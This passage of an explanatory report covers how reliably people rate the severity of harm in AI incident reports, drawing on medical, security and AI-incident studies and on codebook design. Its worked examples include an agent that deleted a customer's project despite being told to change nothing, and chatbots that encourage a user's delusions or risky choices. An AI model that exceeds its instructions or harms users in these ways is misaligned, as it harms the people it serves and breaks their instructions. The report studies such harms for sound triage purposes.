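The researchers also compared the GPs' judgements with their own in 335 cases. Agreement was lower, at 69.0%, but kappa was higher, at 0.37. The GPs often reported harm where the researchers saw substandard care that had harmed nobody. The labels in this smaller set were much more evenly split, so chance alone would have produced only about 51% agreement. Kappas from sets with such different mixes of labels are hard to compare, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the GPs agreed better with the researchers than with each other.

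### How many reports to rate twice

If 2% of reports are severe, a random sample of 150 contains about three severe ones. The sample has a 5% chance of containing none and a 20% chance of containing at most one. Even the 1,000-report example leaves a lot of doubt, because only 32 reports received a severe label from any rater. Treating those 32 as the sample gives a 95% interval for positive agreement of roughly 0.23 to 0.59.

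Getting 50 severe reports by random sampling would mean rating about 2,500 reports twice, which would take about 167 hours at two minutes per reading. A faster method is to oversample likely severe cases and then weight the results so that they represent the whole inbox.

Suppose a rough screen flags 500 of 10,000 reports as possibly severe. Two raters then rate each report in a sample of 250 flagged reports and 250 of the other 9,500. Each flagged report in the sample represents 2 flagged reports, and each unflagged one represents 38 unflagged reports.

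| Result | Flagged sample | Unflagged sample | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters say severe | 80 | 0 | 160 |
| One rater says severe | 40 | 2 | 156 |
| Neither says severe | 130 | 248 | 9,684 |

Weighting lowers positive agreement from 0.79 to 0.67 because the two disagreements among unflagged reports represent 76 in the inbox. The weighted estimate is therefore fragile. It would have been 0.80 if the unflagged sample had contained no disagreements, and 0.58 if it had contained four. If staff can do more double ratings, the unflagged group is probably the best place to add them.

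The prison researchers used a similar design to count harms. GPs read all 6,294 records in a high-risk group and a random sample of 853 from the other 8,732. They found 14 cases of harm in the sample, which the researchers scaled up to 143 for all 8,732 records. The published interval for that estimate is equivalent to about 121 to 168 cases. This seems too narrow, because it is the interval one would get from observing 143 cases directly. Scaling up the uncertainty in a count of 14 gives about 78 to 240. The researchers also kept reviewers from knowing which group a record came from, a precaution worth copying because raters who know that a screen has flagged a report may be more likely to call it severe.

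Small samples can also make agreement look better than it is. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted AI incidents into six classes of failure and had an outside engineer classify 20 of them independently. The two agreed on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00, which Bajaj calls "strong evidence" that experts can apply the classes consistently. But if the true disagreement rate were 14%, two raters would still agree on all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.049), so the result can't rule out a rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. Ruling out anything above 1% would take about 300 agreements in a row. If two raters agree on all three severe reports in a sample of 150, the true disagreement rate on such reports could be as high as 63% at the same confidence level.

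### What counts as good enough

The best-known thresholds for kappa come from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who published them in 1977.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, set a stricter standard. He advised researchers to generally rely on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. Agreement in the 1,000-report example is "fair" by the first standard but does not meet Krippendorff's.

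Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. The same labels can also fall in different bands depending on the measure. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial". The raters in the earlier example who never chose the same severe report would have "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Agreement between the two raters who are right 95% of the time falls from "almost perfect" to "fair" by kappa when severe reports become rare.

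James describes a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks from repeating the same labelling task. A developer could have a second team rate the same sample and compare the results. It could also set a threshold based on the consequences of a disagreement. At a positive agreement of 0.40, replacing one rater with the other would move 12 of 20 severe reports out of the urgent queue and put 12 different ones in. Most developers would probably find that unacceptable if the reports involved overdoses, however a universal cut-off classified the agreement.

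### Agreement on the wrong answer

Reliability means that raters give consistent labels, while validity means that those labels actually measure severity. Two raters who read only the complaint in Report C, "agrees with everything", might agree that it is negligible and both miss a possible death.

A codebook can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. If it tells raters to mark every report that mentions medication as severe, they will agree easily, but the label will mean only that the report mentions medication. James warns that tight deadlines can also raise agreement by encouraging superficial judgements, and that experts with similar backgrounds may share biases.

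Low agreement is more informative about validity than high agreement. In the 1,000-report example, the raters gave opposite labels to 24 reports. If each report has a correct label, one rater was wrong on each of those reports, so the raters made at least 24 errors in total. The statistics can't show whether the raters were right on the 976 reports where they agreed.

To check that, a developer needs evidence from outside the rating process. For a sample of reports, staff could ask users what happened afterwards, or have a clinician assess the potential harm from the full transcript, and compare the results with the original labels. The sample should include reports that both raters called "not severe", because otherwise staff would never find severe cases that both raters missed, like Report C.

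## How much do people agree when they rate harm?

When people rate how badly an event harmed someone, their agreement, measured by kappa, is often around 0.5, though it is as low as 0.2 in some groups and above 0.7 in others. Nearly all of these figures come from medicine, and none of the studies below used complaints from chatbot users, so their results are only a rough guide to what a developer might find in a first trial.

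### Medical raters

The lowest agreement on severity, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.21, comes from a Korean study, *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020). In it, 287 nurses at two hospitals read nine scenarios, including a medication overdose, surgery at the wrong site and a mislabelled specimen. They rated each one on seven levels of harm, from a near miss to a "sentinel event", which the researchers defined as an error that may have contributed to the patient's death. They also judged whether the harm was permanent, temporary or of unknown duration, and kappa for those judgments was 0.28.

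The kappa was 0.21. Based on the published counts, two nurses picked at random would have chosen the same level 36% of the time, neighbouring levels 41% of the time, and levels further apart 23% of the time. They agreed most about wrong-site surgery, which 203 nurses called a sentinel event. This may overstate how much they agreed about the harm, because hospitals commonly use that term for wrong-site surgery whether or not the patient dies. For the mislabelled specimen, 110 nurses chose moderate harm, 66 severe harm and 103 a sentinel event.

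Lee and colleagues modelled their survey on an American one that had produced better agreement. In *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales in rating patient safety events*, Williams, Szekendi and colleagues (2015) surveyed hospital managers responsible for quality, risk and safety. Kappa was 0.51 with the older version of the AHRQ scale and 0.47 with the newer one. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of the managers agreed on a single level. Lee and colleagues suggest that the managers agreed more because they had more practice at rating harm. This is plausible, but the Korean survey also used a different scale, with more levels and with definitions borrowed from NCC MERP's index of medication errors. In *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system*, Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and colleagues had nurses at an American cancer centre score ten scenarios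 with two versions of the AHRQ scale, and the scores were inconsistent.

Training doesn't guarantee much better agreement. In *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events* (Anatchkova, Harik and colleagues, 2013), nine physicians, nurses and pharmacists were trained and then rated the same 400 event descriptions on the AHRQ scale. Their kappa was 0.51, calculated as if guesses fall evenly across the scale's five levels, which means that two raters matched about 61% of the time. The Korean nurses would score 0.25 instead of 0.21 by the same formula, so the formula explains little of the gap between the two groups. The clinicians agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm. Their agreement on severity was good for infections but only fair for medication events, the category closest to Report A.

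Ratings of the same 400 cases look much better when measured by reliability, which Anatchkova and colleagues projected at 0.85 once more than two people rated each case. That figure describes how well the average of several ratings separates worse cases from milder ones. It can be high even if raters don't often choose the same level. For example, if one rater always goes a level higher than another, they never match, but they put the cases in the same order. *Measuring Harm in Health Care* (Walsh, Harik and colleagues, 2017), a later paper by much of the same team, estimated that a single rater would have put about 5% of the reviews for severe harm in the wrong category, and that a second rater greatly improved reliability. Two pharmacists were about as reliable as three physicians.

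NCC MERP's index has produced both good and poor agreement. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) had 101 users of a medication error database sort 27 written scenarios into the index's nine categories, with a kappa of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81). Merging categories that seemed substantially alike, which left six, raised kappa to 0.74. *Development and Interrater Agreement of a Novel Classification System* (Stone, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested the same index on 174 real cases from an ear, nose and throat department, where four physicians reached a kappa of only 0.33. They agreed somewhat more when they used Clavien-Dindo, a scale for surgical complications (0.47), or a new scale introduced in the paper (0.42).

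Several things could explain the gap between 0.61 and 0.33. The department's cases included near misses, as well as surgical problems that the index was not written for. Real records also tend to be messier than scenarios written for a survey. A developer who tests a scale on tidy invented reports should expect agreement to fall when raters use it on real ones.

The highest agreement on severity between raters who had not seen each other's ratings comes from a study of medical AI. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models repeat bad advice from a doctor. They wrote 259 inadvisable next steps for 61 published hospital cases, and clinicians rated the potential harm of each on the WHO scale. Two clinicians independently rated 114 of the steps and gave the same rating to 78.1% of them (kappa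 0.72). Weighted kappa was 0.81 with linear weights and 0.88 with quadratic ones, so their disagreements were usually small. However, they were rating suggestions written by people, and each clinician could read the full case record. A rater with Report A has only one conversation and may not know the user's weight, age or other medicines.

Raters who agree that harm occurred may still disagree about its severity. In *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients*, reviewers in Japan reached a kappa of 0.96 on whether a drug had harmed the patient and 0.95 on whether the harm was preventable. Their kappa was 0.43 on whether the harm was "significant" or "serious or life-threatening".

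Reviewers can also disagree about whether any harm occurred. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether the outcomes in 319 cases were adverse events or due to the patients' underlying disease. One reviewer rated 7% of the cases as adverse events, while another gave at least half of them a score of 5 or more on a six-point scale, where a score of 4 or more counted as an adverse event. All 30 reviewers agreed that seven cases were not adverse events, but they did not unanimously rate any case as an adverse event.

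Studies of whether people agree that harm was preventable are easy to mistake for evidence about severity. Nabhan, Elraiyah and colleagues (2012), in *What is preventable harm in healthcare?*, reviewed 127 publications and found kappas from 0.23 to 0.95 for preventability, but had too little data to analyse severity. They also warn that reviewers agree more easily that harm should have been prevented when they know how the case ended. Similarly, if raters of AI reports learn that the user in Report C died, they may agree that the chatbot's answer was obviously dangerous, although they would have disagreed before they knew.

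### Security raters and their own earlier scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software security flaws by applying a fixed rule to a rater's answers to a set of questions, as NCC MERP's flowchart does. In version 3.1, the rater answers eight questions about a flaw. Five concern the attack, such as whether it works over a network or needs a user to do something, and three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 9 and above are "critical", and those from 7 to 8.9 are "high".

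Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 people who use CVSS at work each score four of eight flaws. The participants had used it for six and a half years on average. The researchers chose questions that experts had called troublesome, so the results show how much people can disagree about common flaws, but probably overstate the disagreement for CVSS as a whole.

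One of the flaws let an attacker store a malicious script on a website, where it would run in the browser of anyone who opened the page. Only 58% of participants said the attack required the user to do something, which is the answer given in the official examples because the victim has to visit the page. Participants had more trouble with "scope", which records whether a flaw in one component affects others beyond its security boundary. For each of the five flaws analysed, about 60% said no and 40% said yes. With that split, two raters would give the same answer 52% of the time. One participant compared asking people for their opinion to tossing coins.

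People could also start with the score they wanted and choose the formula's inputs to match. A participant who thought one weakness deserved a low score arbitrarily picked "physical" access to produce one. Raters of user reports could do the same with component questions, which is another reason to give them a comment box.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one of their two severity ratings. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) fell in a different severity band. Of these, 27 were higher than before and 24 were lower, so the raters had not become stricter or more lenient as a group. The researchers had again picked flaws that people scored inconsistently the first time, but close to half of the ratings changed even though the participants knew the system well.

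In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a team of experts reviewed the records of 25 patients twice, a year apart. For judgements of whether a drug had caused harm, the kappa was 0.74 between the team's first and second reviews, but 0.24 between different reviewers.

FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, released version 4 in November 2023, after the survey. The new version drops Scope and separates passive user interaction, such as opening a page, from active interaction. Those changes address two of the questions that divided Wunder's participants, but the survey covered version 3.1, so it can't show whether raters now agree more.

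### AI incidents

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Two team members coded the incidents independently, using a codebook they had piloted on some of the cases. The team measured agreement on a random 150 incidents before the coders discussed their differences. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm, such as psychological or physical, and 0.67 for the failure mode, meaning how the system or its use went wrong. Kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag that marked a plausible worst case when reports couldn't confirm what had happened.

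None of these three is a severity rating. The worst-case flag comes closest, because it asks raters to judge harm that the evidence doesn't establish, and it had the lowest agreement. Jiao and colleagues treat the flag as only indicative, and findings that depend on failure modes as provisional. The coders struggled most to tell improper use from malicious use, and a breach of social norms from a breach of regulations. A developer's raters will have to draw similar distinctions with less evidence, because a journalist or a court has usually established some facts before an incident enters a public database.

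### Training, experience and tools

The strongest result after training comes from a hospital project. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, three pharmacists classified prescribing errors in children's records. They first practised on the same records and discussed case by case where they differed, which a lecture doesn't offer. The researchers then compared their ratings with those of the most experienced pharmacist, and the lowest kappa for potential severity was 0.76. A year later it was 1.0. The study had no untrained comparison group, and three colleagues who have worked on the same project for a year may have developed habits that a fourth person would not share.

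Almost all the Korean nurses (98.6%) had received patient safety training, mostly through lectures, but only 14% had taken part in case discussions. The researchers gave them no instruction in the scale beyond its definitions. Lee and colleagues conclude that nurses need training in harm assessment. Their survey is consistent with that, but it didn't compare trained nurses with untrained ones. Gates, Baysari and colleagues (2019), in *Standardising the Classification of Harm Associated with Medication Errors*, complain that few studies of medication errors describe their harm ratings well enough for anyone to repeat them, which makes it hard to learn what good training consists of.

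Experience helped raters in some studies but not in others. Among the American managers, kappa with the newer AHRQ scale was 0.58 for the more experienced raters, compared with 0.47 overall. Anatchkova and colleagues found no consistent benefit from experience. In the CVSS survey, years of experience made no difference to how many answers matched the official guidance. However, Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 73 participants in which accuracy rose with experience, and computer science students did worse than security students and professionals.

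Tools for raters have not helped much so far. In a randomised test of NCC MERP's index, participants given a paper or computerised flowchart agreed no more than those given the index alone. Using the online CVSS calculator made no difference to accuracy. Participants who consulted the CVSS documents while scoring were more accurate, as were those who correctly answered questions about tricky cases in the documents. This may be because careful people are more likely to look things up, but about 30% of participants had never read the documents, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Component questions may be useful in other ways, but the evidence gives little reason to expect that a flowchart alone will make raters agree.

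### The results side by side

The figures below use different statistics, scales and mixes of cases, so small differences between them mean little.

| Study | Raters | Material | What they rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 287 Korean nurses | 9 written scenarios | Harm, seven levels; duration | Kappa 0.21; 0.28 |
| Williams and colleagues | US hospital safety managers | 9 written scenarios | Harm, two AHRQ scales | Kappa 0.51 (older), 0.47 (newer) |
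| Anatchkova and colleagues | 9 trained clinicians | 400 event descriptions | Harm, AHRQ scale | Kappa 0.51 |
| *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* | 101 database users | 27 written scenarios | NCC MERP category | Kappa 0.61; 0.74 with six categories |
| Stone and colleagues | 4 physicians | 174 real cases | NCC MERP category | Kappa 0.33 |
| Lopez and colleagues | 2 clinicians | 114 inadvisable next steps | Potential harm, WHO scale | Kappa 0.72; weighted 0.81 or 0.88 |
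| *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients* | Reviewers in Japan | Patient records | Severity, two groups | Kappa 0.43 |
| *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* | 3 trained pharmacists | Children's prescriptions | Potential severity | Kappa at least 0.76; 1.0 a year later |
| Nabhan and colleagues | Reviewers in many studies | Healthcare harm | Preventability | Kappa 0.23 to 0.95 |
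| Wunder and colleagues | 59 CVSS users, nine months apart | 2 software flaws each | CVSS severity band | 57% of repeated ratings unchanged |
| Jiao and colleagues | 2 researchers | 150 child-related AI incidents | Harm category; failure mode; worst-case flag | Alpha 0.73; alpha 0.67; kappa 0.58 |

### What makes raters disagree

Most disagreements are between neighbouring levels. Among the Korean nurses, about 64% of mismatched pairs were one level apart. This is partly because levels differ in how many neighbours they have. Death has only one and moderate harm has two, which may be why clinicians agree most about deaths. Merging neighbouring levels raised agreement on NCC MERP's index but removed distinctions that staff may need.

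Some of those one-level gaps come from the definitions. In the Korean survey, moderate harm meant temporary harm that needed intervention, and severe harm meant permanent harm that needed a hospital stay. A patient who spends a week in hospital and recovers fits neither. One scenario described an allergic reaction to a contrast agent, a substance used in medical scans. Of the 287 nurses, 211 called the harm temporary, yet 115 rated it severe. At least 39 nurses therefore gave both answers, which contradict each other under the survey's definitions. More careful rating would not have fixed this, because no level on the scale fit the case.

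Raters also disagree because reports leave out details. Wunder and colleagues left the three questions about damage out of their analysis of agreement because raters couldn't answer them without knowing more about the affected system. Participants complained of missing context 67 times for those three questions and 8 times for the question about how an attacker gets in. The survey's detailed results therefore concern how attacks work, and the damage questions, which are the part of CVSS closest to harm, may be even harder to rate. Jiao and colleagues couldn't assign any category of individual harm to 112 of their 1,331 incidents. For Report C, a follow-up message to the user might improve agreement more than any change to the scale.

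Most of the evidence that people disagree more about potential harm than about actual harm is indirect, though it seems obvious that they would, since they have to imagine the outcome. Agreement was low on Jiao's worst-case flag and on Stone's mixture of near misses and adverse events, but neither set of researchers compared the two kinds of harm on the same cases. Lopez's clinicians rated only potential harm and agreed more than most people who rate actual harm. They had a detailed case, a defined scale and the training to predict what a bad decision would do to that patient. The pharmacists who agreed so well were also rating potential severity. Having to imagine the outcome may be less of a problem than not knowing enough about the person to imagine it accurately.

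For anyone who works on chatbots, the largest gap is psychological harm, which the NHS already struggles to grade. The medical studies above provide almost no evidence on it, because all eight of Anatchkova's event types, from falls to infections, are primarily physical, and so are the Korean scenarios. Raters would probably agree less about a user who became dependent on a chatbot than they did about broken hips and overdoses, where kappa was 0.5.

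### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

Two raters might give Report A different levels of potential harm because one missed the name of the medicine in the transcript, because they read an unclear instruction differently, or because they predicted different effects from the dose. They could in principle settle these disagreements by rereading the transcript, rewriting the instruction or asking a pharmacologist.

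Raters could also disagree about Report C in a way that looking up more facts would not settle. Suppose two raters accept that the user is an adult who understood the risks of stopping the medication and had thought about it for months, and they agree on how likely the user is to fall ill. One may still think that the chatbot did serious harm by encouraging the choice, while the other thinks that the choice belonged to the user and the chatbot did little wrong by supporting it.

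An incident from Jiao's collection shows how a scale can hide this sort of question. A weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the case as a harm to autonomy because the student had no physical injury. The earlier sample scale has no column for loss of liberty, so raters who followed it would have to treat the episode as distress, and might agree on "minor" if the student seemed fine the next day. A rater who objected would have a valid reason, and recording the objection as poor reliability would be a mistake.

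To tell whether disagreement comes from raters' values, a developer can have people rate some of the same reports again after a few months without seeing their old labels. Someone with a settled view about autonomy should give the same answer twice. The CVSS participants often changed their ratings, and they raised them about as often as they lowered them, which suggests guesswork or an unclear rule. Differences in values probably don't explain why these participants disagreed with each other, since so many of them also disagreed with their own earlier ratings.

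When raters disagree consistently in one direction, this suggests a more stable cause than carelessness. In the prison study, the GPs often saw harm where the researchers did not. Careless errors would have gone both ways, so the two groups were probably using different ideas of what counts as harm. The reviewers also seem to have had different thresholds, since some found adverse events in almost no cases and others in half of them. But a consistent difference does not prove that values are involved, because a person can misread the same instruction in the same way for years. To separate the two causes, raters have to explain their ratings. If they still disagree after accepting the same facts and the same reading of the codebook, the remaining difference is probably about values.

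### When to record a disagreement

If a rater missed a sentence in the transcript, the label should be corrected, and the wrong one is needed only for measuring error rates. If the rule was unclear, someone should clarify it and apply the new version to both reports. If the raters' values differ, the disagreement is worth keeping, with each rater's label and a line of explanation, because talking them into agreement removes information that the company may need later. Jiao and colleagues followed the common practice of resolving disagreements by consensus. They measured agreement first, so readers know how contested the coding was, but can't tell from a final label alone whether the coders disputed it.

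Each report still needs a single position in the queue. Lopez and colleagues used the more severe label whenever their two clinicians disagreed, which happened for 25 of the 114 steps that both had rated. That rule is sensible for triage if missing a severe case is worse than checking a mild one. Compared with using one of the two clinicians at random, it raised about 12 labels, but it could not raise any of the 145 steps that only one clinician had rated. If a developer has two people read some reports and one person read the rest, the reports with two readers will therefore look more severe on average even if they are no different. Storing the original ratings lets analysts correct for this when they compare products or months.

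Using the higher label determines what staff look at next, but not whether a chatbot should support an adult who wants to stop taking medication. If reports like C keep dividing the raters in the same way, the people responsible for the chatbot's behaviour should decide that question and tell the raters which view to apply. Before deciding, they should see which raters were on each side. If clinicians disagree with engineers, for instance, the clinicians may know something about the risk that the engineers don't, which would make the disagreement partly about facts.

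## How is a codebook written, tested and kept up to date?

When raters disagree because an instruction is unclear, someone has to rewrite the instruction and check that the new wording works. The method for doing this comes from content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories to count them. Good published examples of codebooks are scarce. *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* (Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues, 2024) covers 200 articles from four leading psychology journals in which people coded open-ended material. Only 46 of the articles came with a coding manual that described most of its categories and gave examples where needed.

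### From a sample of reports to a draft

A developer starts with a varied sample of real reports. Severe reports are rare, so a purely random sample would contain too few to show where the rules for rating them go wrong. It is better to draw half the sample at random and choose the other half for variety. The chosen half should include reports about agents as well as chatbots, one-line complaints, long transcripts, reports in several languages and cases that staff suspect are severe. Staff should set part of the sample aside unread, because they will need fresh reports to test the draft codebook.

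The first categories can come from existing lists, from the reports themselves or from both. Jiao and colleagues began with general lists of AI harms, then added types for some harms to children, such as sexualization and compulsive use, after a pilot showed that the lists had no good place for them. They also kept two dozen types of wider harm, including noise pollution, that matched none of their 1,331 incidents. Unused categories do little damage in a research database, but they slow down a rater who has two minutes per report. A developer can drop most of them, though an empty "critical" level is worth keeping.

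Kurasaki (2000), in *Intercoder Reliability for Validating Conclusions Drawn from Open-Ended Interview Data*, developed a codebook from the interviews themselves. Three researchers read five of the 20 interviews together and wrote short notes in the margins. After Kurasaki had annotated the other 15, they sorted all the notes into 29 themes and merged overlapping ones until 18 remained. Research assistants who were learning to use the codebook then noticed that one more theme was redundant and that another had a misleading name. Raters should therefore see the codebook while it is still easy to change.

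Each category in a codebook needs its own entry. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study of Korean psychiatrists, every entry had a label, a definition, inclusion and exclusion criteria, and example quotations. The researchers ran a pilot to check whether neighbouring categories overlapped and whether coders could handle very brief answers consistently. The second check is also worth doing for one-sentence complaints.

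Severity levels also need a borderline example and a tie-break rule, since most disagreements are between neighbouring levels. The borderline example should come with a reason, so that raters can apply the same reasoning to cases the codebook doesn't mention. In one of Jiao's worked cases, students in Spain made fake nude images of female classmates. The researchers coded this as harm to dignity instead of psychological harm, because the harm lay in how the images depicted the girls to others.

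### Rules for every report

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has a good set of rules that apply at every level. The paper compared 9,001 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator. Language models did most of the coding, but people could follow the same rules.

The first rule is to code only what is reported to have happened, not what could happen. Harm alleged in a lawsuit or complaint counts as reported, so coders don't have to decide whether the allegation is true. They may use only the records and articles in front of them.

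These rules suit ratings of actual harm, but ratings of potential harm need an exception because the event being rated did not happen. Raters of Report C, for example, need to know what happens to people who stop taking insulin, which the transcript may not explain. A developer could let raters use general facts from an agreed medical reference but forbid them to guess about the user, such as whether a relative would have stepped in.

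Allmendinger and colleagues also require the coder to support every label with the shortest passage that justifies it, copied word for word. A label is void if its passage is not in the source. In one incident, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. The coder supported the label "physical injury" with a sentence about a worker in critical condition and 30 others who needed treatment, and marked the robot's maker "unknown" because no source named it.

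Quotations help explain why raters disagree. If two raters quote different passages, one may have missed something. If they quote the same passage but choose different levels, the definition is probably unclear or the raters hold different values. But a rater can pick a level first and look for a passage afterwards, so recording the reason for the label also helps.

Raters should answer "unknown" when no passage supports a level, although this can make agreement look better than it is. Conry-Murray and colleagues simulated coders who chose categories at random, which should give a kappa of zero. When a quarter of the items were easy matches, such as missing data, kappa rose to 0.30 for the random coders and from 0.76 to 0.83 for good coders. A report that is only a click, with no text or transcript, is also an easy match. Developers should remove such reports before measuring agreement, and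 calculate it with and without the reports that both raters called "unknown".

### What counts as one event

Two raters can't agree on the severity of an event if one rates a single conversation and the other rates three months of them. Allmendinger and colleagues count one harmful event, or one continuous episode, as one incident, and include any later lawsuits and investigations in it. When it is unclear whether two records describe the same incident, they keep them separate, because wrongly merging them would erase an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate.

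Under the same rule, three messages from the customer in Report B about one deletion would count as one event, and ten other customers who lost files would add ten more. The AI Incident Database calls repeats like these ten "variants", which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes as incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. Linking the eleven deletions as variants lets staff see how far the problem has spread without changing the severity of any one event.

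### When two labels fit

Allmendinger and colleagues list rules for ambiguous cases and apply them in a fixed order. The coder first asks whether a person deliberately used AI to cause harm or the system failed on its own. A later rule separates wrong information from wrong actions, such as an agent deleting files. The order matters because an event can fit more than one rule. If a fraudster uses a fabricated video to trick someone, the coder classifies it as misuse under the first rule before considering whether it is misinformation.

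A tie-break can also be nearly mechanical. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) labelled the causes of technical failures, and when an incident had several causes, they chose the one mentioned first in its summary. This is quick and leaves little room for disagreement, but the label then depends on how the summary was written. Conry-Murray and colleagues warn that such shortcuts, including default categories and key phrases, can put items in the wrong category.

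The sample scale covers one kind of tie, since raters use the highest level in any column. It has no rule for a single fact that falls on both sides of a boundary.

### A complete entry for "severe"

The entry below fills that gap. Like the scale, it is an illustration that nobody has tested.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | The worst-affected person suffered, or could credibly have suffered, harm that lasts a year or more, an injury or illness that needs life-saving treatment, distress that needs specialist treatment, or a loss that takes more than a year of work or wages to put right. |
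| Include | Harm that a clinician expects to last a year, even if a year has not yet passed. Lost work that would take more than a year to redo. |
| Exclude | Death, which is critical. A hospital stay without life-saving treatment, followed by recovery within a year, which is moderate. Losses that exceed a year only when added up across users, which belong under spread. |
| Clear example | A user takes the dose a chatbot recommended, stops breathing and needs resuscitation, but recovers within a week. |
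| Borderline example | An agent deletes the only copy of a thesis that took fourteen months to write. The user has notes and expects to rewrite it in ten months. This is moderate, because the scale measures the time needed to put the loss right. |
| Evidence | Quote the passage that gives the length of the harm, the treatment or the size of the loss. For potential harm, quote the facts from which the harm would follow. If there is no such passage, answer "unknown". |
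| Tie-break | If the report gives a range that crosses the boundary, such as "ten to fifteen months", use the upper end and mark the label as a close call. |

Suppose the customer in Report B wrote: "I told it not to change anything and it deleted the whole project. That was a month's work. We restored it from the backup the next day."

For actual harm, the rater quotes "restored it from the backup the next day". The customer lost about a day, so the rating is minor. For potential harm, the rater supposes that there was no backup and quotes "a month's work". Redoing it would take between a week and a year, so the rating is moderate.

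The entry settles two disagreements that raters might otherwise have. One rater may think the event is severe because the agent ignored a direct instruction. That is alarming, and staff should record it as the type of failure, but it doesn't increase the customer's loss. Another may imagine that the project was for a client and that the customer would have been fired, but nothing in the report supports this.

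If the customer had written only "my doctoral research", with no hint of how long it would take to redo, the rater would answer "unknown" for potential harm and staff would need to ask. Staff can later use the close-call marks to count how many severe labels depend on the tie-break. If many do, the boundary is probably in the wrong place.

### Testing the draft

At least two raters then label the same reports without seeing each other's answers. Staff review each disagreement, note which levels the raters confused and which passages they quoted, and rewrite the entries that caused the disagreements. The raters then label new reports, because they might remember what the group decided about the old ones.

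Conry-Murray and colleagues recommend clearly separating practice from testing. During practice, raters may discuss cases and calculate kappa as often as they like. The team decides beforehand when practice will end, for example after agreement passes 90% twice in a row, and sets the threshold for the test before seeing the results. The test must not include any reports raters discussed in practice.

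Repeated testing also makes it more likely that raters will pass by luck. Suppose a set of raters is not good enough but has a 20% chance of passing any one test. Their chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 49%. Choosing among raters causes a similar problem. Conry-Murray and colleagues simulated six mediocre coders with an average kappa of 0.64 as a group. In 52% of the simulations, at least one pair reached 0.70. A developer should therefore keep the results of every test and every rater, including the failures.

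Ranganathan and colleagues at Microsoft followed many of these steps. They studied 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs AI models for customers. Two raters labelled about 20% of the incidents with a draft codebook, settled their differences and refined the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. The researchers independently relabelled a random sample of 31 of these incidents and reached a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00).

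Severity raters will probably not do as well. The four labels in that study were causes, such as infrastructure failures and errors in the software that runs the model. Engineers can often find a cause in the system's logs, but logs don't show how badly a user was hurt. The result also depends on only two or three disagreements. The engineers labelled nearly the whole collection, including the pilot incidents, so about six of the 31 test cases had probably helped shape the rules. Without a kappa for the draft rulebook, readers can't tell how much the revision helped.

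The researchers used the incidents' existing severity labels to select them but did not test the labels. One level, 2.5, is for incidents that had as much impact as level 2 but that staff resolved during business hours. This definition mixes the harm with how staff handled it, and a good codebook entry would keep the two separate.

After the test, someone has to settle the remaining disagreements. If one rater is a recognised expert, such as a pharmacist for Report A, that person's label should normally stand. Otherwise the raters can discuss the report or pass it to a third rater who has already proved reliable. Conry-Murray and colleagues also allow averaging for continuous ratings, but severity levels aren't continuous.

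The developer then freezes the codebook, gives it a version number and stores that number with every label. Raters will keep finding problems, which staff can log and deal with together in the next version, because nobody can compare labels if the codebook changes every week.

### Events that resist classification

Some events will not fit the rules, however carefully staff write them. Paeth and colleagues describe four recurring problems at the AI Incident Database, even though its editors have had years of practice and more than 750 incidents to learn from.

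Some events have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm's faulty parts came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations because many children went into foster care. Editors could treat the scandal as one incident or count each family separately. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions over several months raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A codebook can treat the conversations as one episode, but a rater who receives the report halfway through has to rate harm that is still going on.

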